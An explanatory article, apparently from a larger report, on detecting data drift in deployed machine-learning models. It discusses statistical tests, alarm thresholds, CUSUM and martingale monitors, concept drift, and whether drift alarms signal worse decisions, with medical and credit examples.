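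The classifier's soft outputs detected drift best overall, and a deployed classifier already produces them. Reducing them to a single predicted class lost much of the signal. The researchers were surprised that many separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, despite a strict correction for multiple testing.

The averages combine shifts with very different detection rates. With soft outputs and 100 images, the method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones, and even with 10,000 images it detected only 54% of small shifts. When a shift affected a tenth of the images, the detection rate was 25% with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. The method detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time, even at the largest sample size. But when every live image was a zero and some of the images were also distorted, 20 images were enough every time. The 47% figure is an average over shifts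 that the researchers chose, so a hospital should not expect the same detection rate from its own monitor.

One alarm came from unaltered data. The tests indicated that MNIST's original training and test sets were not random samples from the same source, although researchers usually treat them that way. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. The difference was real but did not harm the classifier.

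In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment with their own code. Their detection rates differed from the originals by three to five percentage points on average for KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD. They did not repeat the soft-output method, so the most useful result still lacks this confirmation.

### Later comparisons disagree about the winner

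*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated daily monitoring of census records with 14 features. The simulation gradually increased people's ages over ten days and gave each detector 200 records a day. When the final shift was 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the drift days, the PSI on 84%, and a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones on 46%. MMD never raised an alarm. When the final shift was only five years, the KS test raised an alarm on 30% of the drift days and the PSI on 40%, while the classifier and MMD raised none.

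Singh attributes MMD's failure to its default kernel, but the features' units may also have contributed. The dataset includes a census weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands, and the preprocessing Singh lists does not include rescaling. If he left the features in their original units, a 20-year change in age would hardly alter the distance between two people's records. Tests that check each feature separately also have an advantage when only one feature out of 14 shifts.

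MMD performed best when Pullu and colleagues tested detectors at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, on a table of 137.5 million rows. They attached an artificial label to each row and changed its relation to the features partway through. The detectors compared features and labels together. When the change was strong, a fast approximation of MMD raised alarms in about 80% of the altered stretches and 3% of the unaltered ones. The 3% is slightly optimistic, because the researchers had set the threshold partly on the same unaltered stretches. When the change affected fewer than 0.6% of labels, no detector was reliable.

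The KS test, applied column by column, raised an alarm in every stretch of data, whether or not the data had been altered. Some columns behaved like identification numbers, so they always differed between the reference and live samples, which came from different positions in the tables. Including such columns can make the test useless for detecting drift.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, studied a more natural shift by training networks on one collection of aerial photographs and testing them on two others. The accuracy of one small network fell from 98% to 84% on the harder collection. They applied eight tests from two free software libraries to batches of 16, 32 or 64 images. For that network and collection, the Cramér-von Mises test, a relative of KS that adds up the squared gaps between the curves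 instead of taking the largest, detected the shift reliably with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance needed far more images. But how well the same test worked varied between networks and collections, so the researchers recommend using data that resemble the intended use to choose a method.

They also tried six methods that score each image separately, without waiting for a batch. For the small network, these had AUROC values between 0.71 and 0.77, meaning that a shifted image looked more unusual than an ordinary one 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such scores may help rank images for inspection, but they are too weak to replace tests on batches.

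### Text and embeddings

Text can't be grouped into bands the way ages can, so monitors usually convert it into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) applies KS and MMD to embeddings. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies KS to a classifier's scores and MMD to its embeddings. The second paper compares a sliding window of recent cases with a frozen reference, because a reference that kept updating could change along with a slow drift, and no alarm would go off.

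*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) shows that the best test for data with many dimensions depends on how the data drift. The paper compares tests on artificial samples of 250 points with up to 2,500 dimensions. When the average shifted, MMD and Hotelling's test, a classical comparison of averages, did best. When the points spread out around the same average, the paper's own test did best and MMD came second. The new test counts how often a reference point's nearest neighbour is another reference point. An older test that counts neighbours in both samples detected almost nothing in this case, although it uses nearly the same information.

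With moderate samples of real text, most of the tests could tell abstracts written by people from those written by GPT-4. But Zakharov and colleagues' formula for their test's false-alarm rate was unreliable on real embeddings. Random relabelling, as in the permutation test for MMD, brought the rate back close to the intended 5%. Other tests whose formulas assume well-behaved data probably have the same problem.

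An embedding can also discard the difference that matters. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) points out that distinct texts can have the same embedding, and no test on the embeddings can then tell them apart. Two prescriptions that differ only in a decimal point might have very similar embeddings, so a monitor for prescriptions would do better to extract the dose and test it as a number.

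### The change that no input statistic can detect

Suppose a new infection raises the share of feverish patients who are urgent from 25% to 40%. Just as many patients arrive with a fever as before, and their recorded readings look the same. This is pure concept drift, in which P(y|X) changes and P(X) does not.

Any statistic T that uses only the inputs has the same distribution before and after such a change, because the inputs do. If an alarm sounds when T exceeds a threshold, then

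P(alarm | drift) = P(alarm | no drift)

Under strict concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs does not. A monitor that sees only the inputs is then no better than a random alarm with the same false-alarm rate, even with more patients or a more sophisticated statistic. Adding the model's scores and confidences doesn't help, because a fixed formula calculates them from the inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank shares, showing that no combination of the model's uncertainty scores detects this kind of market change better than chance.

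In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Pullu and colleagues simulated pure concept drift with 20 artificial data streams from five families, designed so that only the relation between inputs and labels changed. The change in every substitute measure of performance was exactly zero. The PSI and the chi-squared test, applied to single features, detected nothing in four families, and detected drift in the fifth only because of a flaw in the program that generated the data.

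MMD and several related tests detected the drift in all five families when they compared inputs and true labels together. KS tests on each column, including the label, missed two families because they don't measure how the label and the features vary together. Most live monitors don't have true labels. Pullu and colleagues suggest that a deployed monitor could use the model's own predictions instead, but that cannot reveal pure concept drift, because when neither the model nor the inputs change, the predictions don't change either.

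Detecting this kind of drift therefore requires outcomes. Rotalinti and colleagues list accuracy, sensitivity and similar performance measures for detecting it, and distances between distributions for detecting the other kinds. But no detector that uses only the model's errors can find every real change, according to research cited in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*. For example, a model might become worse for one group and better for another by the same amount, leaving its overall error rate unchanged.

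Defenders of input monitoring can reply that pure concept drift is a special case. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors without labels rely on the assumption that the inputs and their relation to the outcome often change together. Both changed when the walk-in clinic took away many of the emergency department's non-urgent patients. After about 440 patients, a chi-squared test could detect the small rise in the share of arrivals with a fever. But that rise gives little idea of what happened to the decisions, because the probability that a feverish patient was urgent rose far more.

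## How is a drift threshold set?

A drift threshold is the limit someone sets on a drift statistic, above which an alarm is raised. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms from ordinary day-to-day variation, but the model then scores a changed population for longer before anyone finds out. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, adapt the control charts used in factories and hospitals to medical AI. They want charts that detect important changes as early as possible while keeping the false alarm rate below a preset limit.

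### From reference data to a number

Suppose that the invented emergency department sees 200 patients a day and wants to monitor their ages. Its engineers could set the threshold as follows:

1. Choose the reference data. Here they are three years of visits, with 40% of patients under 40, 35% aged 40 to 69, and 25% aged 70 or over.
2. Choose the batch size, here one day's 200 patients.
3. Choose the smallest change that matters. Here it is a move of five percentage points from the youngest band to the oldest, which would then hold 30% of patients.
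4. Estimate how much the statistic varies by chance, by drawing many random batches of 200 from the reference data and calculating the statistic for each.
5. Decide how many false alarms the staff can tolerate, and pick the threshold that random batches exceed only that often.
6. Calculate how long the monitor would take to detect the change from step 3. If the delay is too long, go back and alter the batch size, the statistic or the tolerated number of false alarms.

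*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* describes how to carry out steps 4 and 5. A program simulates b batches using the reference shares, calculates the statistic for each, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the result whose position is b(1 − α) rounded down. With 100,000 simulated days and one tolerated false alarm a year, about 274 results are above the threshold.

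With three bands and the chi-squared statistic X², a formula can replace the simulation, because X² exceeds a value x by chance with a probability of about e^(−x/2). The threshold for a false-alarm rate α is therefore −2 ln α. The table shows the effects of each choice of α, including approximate delays for the five-point change.

| False-alarm rate per day | Threshold for X² | False alarms a year | Chance of an alarm on each day after the change | Average delay |
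|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0 | 18 | 35% | 3 days |
| 1% | 9.2 | 4 | 16% | 6 days |
| 0.27% | 11.8 | 1 | 8% | 12 days |

The batch size matters as much as the threshold. If the department tested a week's 1,400 patients together and still allowed one false alarm a year, it would catch the five-point change at the first full weekly check about 98% of the time. For a ten-point change the daily test is better, because it has a 62% chance of raising an alarm each day and detects the change in less than two days on average.

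All these figures assume that patients arrive independently. In practice, a coach crash or a flu outbreak brings in many similar patients at once, so real days vary more than simulated ones and cause more false alarms. Drawing whole past days at random, instead of single patients, preserves some of this variation. Regular differences between summer and winter need a baseline from the same part of earlier years.

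Step 3 is the hardest because statistics can't settle it. It helps to express the change in units that people can judge. *A critical review* suggests using the overlap between two distributions, which is the smaller of their two shares in each band, added up over all bands. An overlap of 0.95 means that 5% of cases have moved to another band.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) links a tolerated shift to the change it could cause in a lender's average predicted default rate. If no risk grade's share of borrowers changes by more than δ, that average changes by at most δ times the sum of the grades' default rates. With five grades whose default rates are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, a tolerance of two percentage points limits the change to 0.6 percentage points. The bound assumes that each grade's default rate stays the same, so it does not cover concept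 drift.

### The customary limits of 0.1 and 0.25

Many monitors use two fixed limits for the PSI instead of this procedure. Under these limits, a value below 0.1 requires no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 requires investigation, and a higher value is a sign that the model needs rebuilding. Potgieter and colleagues trace the index's name and these limits to Lewis's 1994 work on credit scoring, which gave the limits in an example and formulated no statistical hypothesis. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use the limits without reference to the rate of false alarms or missed changes.

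A short approximation shows what those rates are. If a band's share changes from p to q and the change is small, ln(q/p) is close to (q − p)/p. Substituting this into the formula for the PSI gives

n × PSI ≈ n × Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ = X²

where n is the number of new cases. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is very large, n × PSI therefore follows roughly the chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bands. The mean of that distribution is B − 1, so with ten bands, Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* gives this as the usual number, chance alone produces an average PSI of 9/n.

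| New cases | Average PSI without any change | Chance that it exceeds 0.1 | Value it exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 2% | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | almost none | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 0.00009 | almost none | 0.00017 |

Even if the population hasn't changed, a lender that investigates every PSI above 0.1 will investigate about a third of batches of 100 new cases. A small reference sample makes false alarms more common. With n new cases and m reference cases, the average PSI for an unchanged population is about 9 × (1/n + 1/m). When both samples have 100 cases, that is 0.18, twice the average with a very large reference sample. Some lenders do have batches this small. Potgieter and colleagues point to South African banks with portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers.

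The approximation slightly underestimates how often the PSI gives a false alarm. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million batches for each of several sample sizes. With ten equal bands, 50 cases and no change, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of batches, whereas the formula predicts 19%. With 100 cases, it did so in 0.9% of batches, against a predicted 0.3%. So simulation is safer than the formula for small batches.

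Their simulations also included a real change, equivalent to a PSI of 0.1 in the whole population. A change of that size occurs, for example, if five of ten equal bands grow from 10% to about 13% of cases and the other five shrink to about 7%. The PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of batches of 50 cases, 25% of batches of 100, 4% of batches of 200 and almost no batches of 500. Alarms were less likely in larger batches because the smaller batches had exceeded the limit mainly by chance.

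That last result is not necessarily a fault. In a large sample the PSI measures the size of a change almost exactly, so a fixed limit is a judgement about how much change to tolerate. With a fixed limit, a large lender avoids the alarms that an ordinary significance test would raise about trivial changes. But nobody has shown that 0.1 is the right tolerance for any particular model. The five-point change in the emergency department has a PSI of 0.016, so a monitor with the customary limit would not raise an alarm, however many patients it counted.

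### Forty features, every day

A model usually has many input features, and the daily test on each one can raise a false alarm. If a monitor tests 40 features every day at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it will raise 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms a day on average. If the features vary independently, at least one alarm will sound on 87% of days, often enough that staff will soon stop reading them.

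To get only one false alarm a year from the whole monitor, each test needs a false-alarm rate of

1 / (40 × 365) ≈ 0.00007

Correlation between features doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it tends to cluster them on the same days.

This correction makes the monitor much slower. In the emergency department, the threshold for X² would rise from 11.8 to about 19.2, and the average delay for the five-point change would grow from 12 days to between three and four months. Testing fewer things would shorten the delay. Feng and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to the inputs that the model relies on most. Another option is to test the classifier's outputs, which did best in the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues and replace dozens of features with a few numbers. Keeping the evidence from earlier days would also make the monitor faster.

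### Adding up small differences

A daily test that just misses its threshold ten days in a row never sounds an alarm, although ten such days would be very unlikely without a change. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the daily differences together. Let zₜ be the difference between the value at check t and its usual mean, measured in standard deviations. For an upward change, the chart calculates

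Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

starting from S₀ = 0, and sounds an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is subtracted at every check. If nothing has changed, z averages zero, so the sum tends to fall by k per check and keeps returning to zero. If the mean has risen by one standard deviation and k is 0.5, the sum grows by 0.5 per check on average and reaches 5 after about ten checks. A second sum does the same for downward changes.

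The allowance determines which changes the chart finds fastest. The statistics program JMP sets it by default to half the shift that the user wants to detect. The limit h then settles the trade between false alarms and delay, which engineers describe by the average run length, the mean number of checks before an alarm. Tables by the software company SAS give these values for a chart that watches both directions with an allowance of 0.5:

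| Limit h | Checks before a false alarm | After a shift of 0.5 standard deviations | After a shift of 1 | After a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 17 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 168 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 51 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Raising the limit by 1 delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by about two checks but makes false alarms nearly three times as rare. The usual alternative, a Shewhart chart, tests each check separately and sounds an alarm beyond three standard deviations. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* lists an average of 370 checks between false alarms for this chart. It would need about 44 checks to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with ten for the CUSUM at h = 5. The Shewhart chart detects a sudden shift of three standard deviations slightly faster, in two checks compared with 2.6 for the CUSUM.

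The CUSUM suits the emergency department well. Among 200 patients a day, the share aged 70 or over varies by chance with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a five-point rise is about 1.6 standard deviations. For a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the SAS table gives a delay of less than six days at h = 5, with a false alarm every 465 days on average. For 40 such charts to produce one false alarm a year overall, each would have to average 14,600 days between false alarms. Extrapolation from the table puts the required h at about 8.4 and the delay at about nine days, compared with months for the separate daily tests.

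These numbers hold only under the tables' assumptions. Feng and colleagues note that a CUSUM assumes a known mean and variance before the change. A department that estimates them from a few weeks of data could get far more false alarms than it planned for. The same happens if one busy day makes the next more likely to be busy. The time to a false alarm also varies widely. With a mean of 465 checks, half of all false alarms come within about 320.

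### Checking after every case

A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Some newer methods instead limit the probability that a false alarm ever occurs, however long the monitor runs and however often someone checks it. If staff repeat an ordinary 5% test as data accumulate and stop at the first significant result, the probability of a false alarm rises above 5%.

One family of methods works like a gambler who bets that the data have changed. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the standard version before extending it:

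1. When a case's true outcome arrives, the program calculates how strange the case is, for example by the size of the model's error.
2. It calculates p, the share of cases at least as strange among a set of calibration cases and the new one, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets before seeing each p. A bet on small values multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p, so a very strange case with p = 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and an ordinary one with p = 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55.
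4. The alarm sounds when the capital reaches a limit c.

If nothing has changed, no betting strategy has an expected gain. Mathematicians call such a fair game a martingale, and Ville proved in 1939 that

P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

With a limit of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. Thirteen cases in a row with p = 0.05 would trigger the alarm.

The standard version sounds an alarm at any change it can detect, including harmless ones. WATCH gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new population. If patients have only become younger, for example, the weighted comparison can adjust for this, and the gambler wins nothing. A second gambler bets using only the inputs, and the program starts the reweighting when that gambler's capital passes a limit. If both gamblers win after that, the program diagnoses a change in the inputs too severe to adjust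 for. If only the first wins, it diagnoses concept drift.

Prinster and colleagues took data from an American survey of medical spending and introduced a harmless change in the mix of people after 500 cases. The standard martingale raised an alarm, while the weighted one adapted and did not. They then simulated harmful concept drift in three datasets, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm held at 1%. The weighted martingale detected the drift after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for an earlier method that tracks errors directly. Unweighted martingales were just as fast, so weighting reduces unnecessary alarms but does not speed up detection.

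Such a strong guarantee slows detection, and Prinster and colleagues also offer a weaker one. A variant called the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure guarantees an average run length of at least c. With c set at 20,000 cases, its delays fell to 102, 156 and 143 cases. The researchers describe it as significantly faster than a comparable method that checks errors after every case, but on the second dataset, which records bicycle rentals, that method was slightly faster, at 154 cases.

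WATCH needs true outcomes, so a lender that takes a year to learn who has defaulted could not start counting those 116 cases until then. Bad weight estimates alone can also trigger an alarm. Early versions of the paper omitted a condition that the guarantee requires. Without it, successive p-values may depend on each other. The condition holds in the setting the researchers tested, so the omission does not affect their experimental results.

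### Thresholds in a radiology monitor

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, show how these choices work in practice at a hospital. They installed a monitor at two NHS trusts in Britain and fed it 1,462 stored chest X-rays as if they were arriving live. Two commercial AI products read the images. The monitor tracked the images, the products' findings and how often human readers agreed with those findings, without needing the correct diagnoses.

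For the images, a network turned each X-ray into an embedding, which a standard method reduced to 27 numbers. The monitor then calculated Hotelling's T², a distance from the average image that accounts for how the numbers vary together. To set the threshold, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from the images with replacement and recorded the 90th percentile of T² in each. The threshold was 53.3, the 95th percentile of those 1,000 values.

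At the first trust, 78 of 898 images (8.7%) exceeded the threshold. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of these had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. But the method almost entirely determines the number of alerts in advance, because a threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of a set of images will flag slightly under 10% of that set, whether the images are good or bad. The 8.7% rate is therefore weak evidence of image quality at the hospital. A threshold set on older, accepted images and applied to new ones would be more informative.

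The researchers monitored the products' findings with a risk-adjusted CUSUM. A statistical model fitted to the baseline cases predicts the probability p of a positive finding from the patient's age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, they added ln(2/(1 + p)) to a running sum for each positive finding and ln(1/(1 + p)) for each negative one. With p = 0.1, a positive finding adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. The sum drifts down if positives occur at the expected rate and up if their odds have doubled. They used a second chart to detect a halving of the odds.

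No simple formula gives the limit when p differs between patients. For each finding, Luis and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 runs in which nothing changed and chose the limit that about 5% of the runs crossed. They got four signals. One product began to report diffuse upper airspace opacity more often and two abnormalities of the aorta less often, and the other reported masses in the middle of the chest more often. The researchers ran a separate chart for every finding, product and direction, did not correct for the number of charts, and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. Eighty charts with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce four false signals on average.

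The data on human readers show how much a threshold depends on what it is applied to. At the second trust, a regression across all four readers found that agreement with the AI rose over ten sessions, from about 70% to 83% on the fitted curve (p = 0.02), yet no individual reader's CUSUM crossed its limit. One reader's agreement rose while another's fell, and each chart covered only 180 decisions. Luis and colleagues can't tell whether the overall rise reflects overreliance or justified trust, and they leave setting escalation thresholds to future work.

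### Separate levels for warning and action

It makes sense to set a lower threshold for an alert that has an engineer spend a few minutes looking at a chart than for one that switches off the model, which can disrupt a whole department. The emergency department could send a warning when X² exceeds 9.2, which would happen by chance about four times a year, and reserve stronger action for 11.8 or higher. *A critical review* similarly suggests that lenders use a smaller tolerance to prompt investigation and a larger one to decide when to rebuild the model.

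Lewis's limits already had two levels, and Potgieter and colleagues were the first to attach error rates to them. They start from a tolerated shift δ in any band and a larger shift Mδ. They set the upper threshold so that a population within δ of the reference exceeds it with probability at most α₁, which limits needless rebuilding. They set the lower threshold so that a population in which almost every band has moved by Mδ stays below it with probability only α₂. If the result falls between the two thresholds, the lender keeps the model and watches it more closely.

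The method accounts for sample size, which the PSI does not, but its recommended settings make the tolerated shift too small for large samples. Potgieter and colleagues advise setting δ to a fixed multiple, c, of the smallest standard error among the bands. With ten equal bands and c = 1, the tolerated shift is 3 percentage points for 100 borrowers, about 1 point for 1,000 and 0.03 points for a million. A large bank would again be rebuilding models because of trivial changes. It could avoid this by choosing δ according to the consequences of a shift and calculating c from that.

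With the lower threshold, the method is also poor at detecting a shift confined to one or two grades, although Potgieter and colleagues present the tolerance as a limit on each grade. In an example with 1,000 borrowers in ten equal bands, c = 1, M = 2 and both error probabilities at 5%, the lender misses the change 5% of the time if every band moves by Mδ, or 1.9 points. If only two bands move by that amount and the rest don't move, the lender misses the change about 90% of the time.

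### When the reference follows the data

All the thresholds described so far rely on fixed reference data. Engineers often prefer to refresh the data, for instance by comparing each week with the one before, so that the monitor stops raising alarms about a change everyone has already accepted. However, slow drift can then go unnoticed.

Suppose the share of emergency patients aged 70 or over rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 25% to about 35% in two years. With 1,400 patients a week, the difference between successive weeks varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, sixteen times the weekly rise. A monitor that compares each week with the one before therefore sounds alarms about as often as it would without any drift. If it compares each week with a frozen reference instead, the gap reaches 2.6 points after six months, more than twice the standard deviation of a single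 week's share, and keeps growing.

If the data drift at a steady rate r and the reference trails the live data by a time L, the gap between them grows to r × L and stays there. To detect a five-point change that builds up at 0.1 points a week, the department needs a reference at least 50 weeks old. Lowering the threshold to compensate for a newer reference would cause many more false alarms.

The same weakness can affect sequential tests. WATCH adds new cases to its calibration set until the second gambler detects a change in the inputs, then freezes the set. If a drift is too slow to be detected early, drifted cases could join the set before it is frozen. FAMOS fitted its risk models only to baseline cases, so its CUSUM charts don't have this problem.

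A frozen reference keeps the alarm on after a harmless but permanent change. The department can instead keep two references, a recent one to detect sudden changes and one frozen when the model was last validated to detect slow ones. Staff would replace the frozen reference only after checking that the model still works on the new population, and they would keep the old one so that later changes can still be measured against it. This requires storing the data. FAMOS kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and it had deleted the second trust's data by the time the researchers came to extract it.

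## Does a drift alarm mean that decisions have become worse?

A drift alarm means that the data have changed, but the model's decisions may still be as good as before, or better. Drift is harmful only if it makes decisions worse by more than a stated tolerance.

Suppose the model in the invented emergency department is right for 95% of patients under 40 and 90% of older patients. Patients under 40 make up 40% of arrivals, so the model is right 92% of the time overall. Then a nearby sports injury clinic closes, and the share of patients under 40 rises to 55%. On a day with 200 patients and exactly this mix, the chi-squared statistic is at least 18.8, well above the department's threshold of 11.8. The alarm sounds even though the model's overall accuracy has risen to 92.75%, since more of its patients are now under 40.

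Decisions can also get worse while the inputs look stable. Suppose a faulty oximeter, which measures oxygen saturation, starts to read too high. Each day, nurses use it on two of the 200 patients, both short of breath, and the error causes the model to underrate one urgent patient. The distribution of saturation readings shifts by at most 0.01 on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov scale. The test would need about 18,500 patients, or three months, to detect a shift that small, and by then the model would have underrated about 90 urgent patients.

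A short formula covers both cases. Divide the patients into groups, and let group g make up a share p of the reference data and q of the live data. Let e be the model's old error rate in that group and e′ its new one. Then

change in overall error rate = Σ (q − p) × e + Σ q × (e′ − e)

where both sums run over all groups. The left sum is the effect of a different mix of patients. It is zero if the model makes errors equally often in every group, however far the mix shifts. The right sum is the effect of new error rates within the groups. A monitor that uses only inputs can measure q − p, but it can't measure e′.

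### Outcomes come late, in part, or altered

Staff can count errors only once they know the correct answer to each decision, and they often have to wait for it. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of a model that predicts death within six months. Nobody can fully check its January predictions until July.

Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a lender can find out whether an applicant will repay only by granting the loan. If its model starts to reject reliable applicants, the lender cannot detect the mistake from repayment records, because those applicants never received loans.

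The decision can also change the outcome. Suppose the emergency department's model flags 100 patients as urgent, and 60 of them would deteriorate without prompt treatment. Treatment prevents this in 45 of the 60, so only 15 deteriorate. Judging the model by what happened next would give 85 false alarms instead of 40, and if treatment improved, the model would appear to get worse. A doctor could instead review the readings taken on arrival and judge whether each patient needed urgent care. That avoids the problem, but it takes time and replaces an observed outcome with the doctor's opinion.

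### X-rays before and during COVID-19

The arrival of COVID-19 gave researchers a natural test of whether a model's performance changes when its data drift. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A neural network checked each image for 14 findings. From March 2020, a pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs went from uncommon to frequent, while fewer patients came in with other diseases.

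The researchers compared three drift detectors with ordinary performance tracking. One detector used an autoencoder to compress each image to 512 numbers, another used the network's 14 outputs, and the third combined the two. All three applied MMD, which compares whole records, to samples of 500 images from periods about a month apart.

The combined detector raised an alarm when COVID-19 arrived and again when the first wave ended, each time with a delay. Performance hardly changed. Kore and colleagues measured it by AUROC, averaged over the findings. AUROC is here the probability that the network scores an X-ray with a finding higher than one without it. They conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. Their result also means that detected drift was poor evidence of a change in AUROC.

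AUROC can miss harm because it depends only on how a model ranks cases. If every urgency score in the emergency department fell by ten points, AUROC would stay the same, but patients who used to score 75 would no longer go straight to a doctor. The network also had no category for COVID-19, and the answers used to grade it came from software that read the radiologists' reports. The study therefore shows that the network ranked cases about as well as before for 14 established findings, but it doesn't show that the network was safe to use in the pandemic.

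Average scores can also hide harm. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more.

In other artificial tests, with 4,000 images per sample, the combined detector detected a shift towards patients aged 18 to 35 when they made up an extra 5% of the sample. It detected a shift towards patients over 65 only when they made up an extra 30%. AUROC was fairly stable in most of these tests, so the difference in sensitivity had little to do with harm. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

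A later study from Toronto, with some of the same researchers, found a closer link between drift alarms and worse performance. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals to study a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The detector applied MMD to the model's outputs and did not need to know which patients had died. The shifts it found coincided with worse performance, either overall or in particular groups of patients. For example, one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12.

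One plausible reason for the difference is that this model used laboratory results directly, so a change in testing altered its inputs. Subasri and colleagues also chose changes they expected might be harmful, so their results don't show how often an ordinary alarm signals a harmful change. In one comparison, whether performance had fallen even depended on the measure. When a model trained at community hospitals was applied at academic ones, AUROC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but a measure that puts more weight on whether predicted deaths occur fell by 0.26.

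### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Like drift, a single unusual input does not necessarily lead to a worse decision. Many safety monitors reject any input that looks unlike the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this is only a substitute for the real task of rejecting wrong answers.

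They first object that there is no objective point at which inputs become "unfamiliar". When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. A monitor that rejected every picture from the first step on would discard many correct answers.

They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using two networks and 27 sets of unusual images. Because they knew where each image came from, the simulated detector never confused familiar images with unfamiliar ones. Some sets contained objects that the network had no category for, so every answer was wrong. The detector should do best on these sets, but in more than half of the tests on them it missed over 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. With blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images, the detector missed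 more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

Even the 7% makes such a detector look better than it would in most real uses, where unfamiliar images are rarer than in these tests. Suppose a network is wrong about 6.3% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones. With 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 10,000 of the network's 10,630 errors, or 94%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 unfamiliar ones, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%.

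Monitors also rank differently on the two tasks. Of the six real monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, one caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead when scored on unfamiliar inputs. Developers who choose a monitor by the usual benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose using several kinds of monitor together. Their example is a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Fixed rules check that the aircraft's position and angles are within the range the system was designed for. A statistical check flags images with unusual brightness, colour or detail. A third monitor compares the network's internal signals with those it produced when it was right. Fog doesn't change the aircraft's position, so the rules don't detect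 it and the image check has to. If the network misjudges an ordinary picture in clear weather, only the monitor of its internal signals might detect the error.

### Labelling the most unusual cases

When an alarm sounds, staff can check whether the drift is harmful by getting correct labels for some of the new cases. Rabanser and colleagues tried to keep the number small by choosing the cases that their classifier, which distinguished old data from new, most confidently identified as new. They then compared the deployed model's answers on these cases with the correct labels, and treated the drift as harmful if the model was often wrong.

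In one test, the deployed model had been trained to recognise 100 objects from photographs taken from one side, and the new photographs showed the other side. The drift detectors easily detected the change, but the model's accuracy did not fall. In another test, with distorted handwritten digits, accuracy on the most unusual digits fell well below its original level, and the researchers correctly classed the shift as harmful. They report that the method needed only one label for every 100 to 1,000 cases.

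The method can exaggerate the harm, because the most unusual cases are not typical of the new data. Suppose that a tenth of the images are distorted, and the model gets half of those and 95% of the rest right. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, but labelling only the distorted images would give an estimate of 50%. The method also fails under pure concept drift, because the old and new inputs look alike.

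### Estimating accuracy without labels

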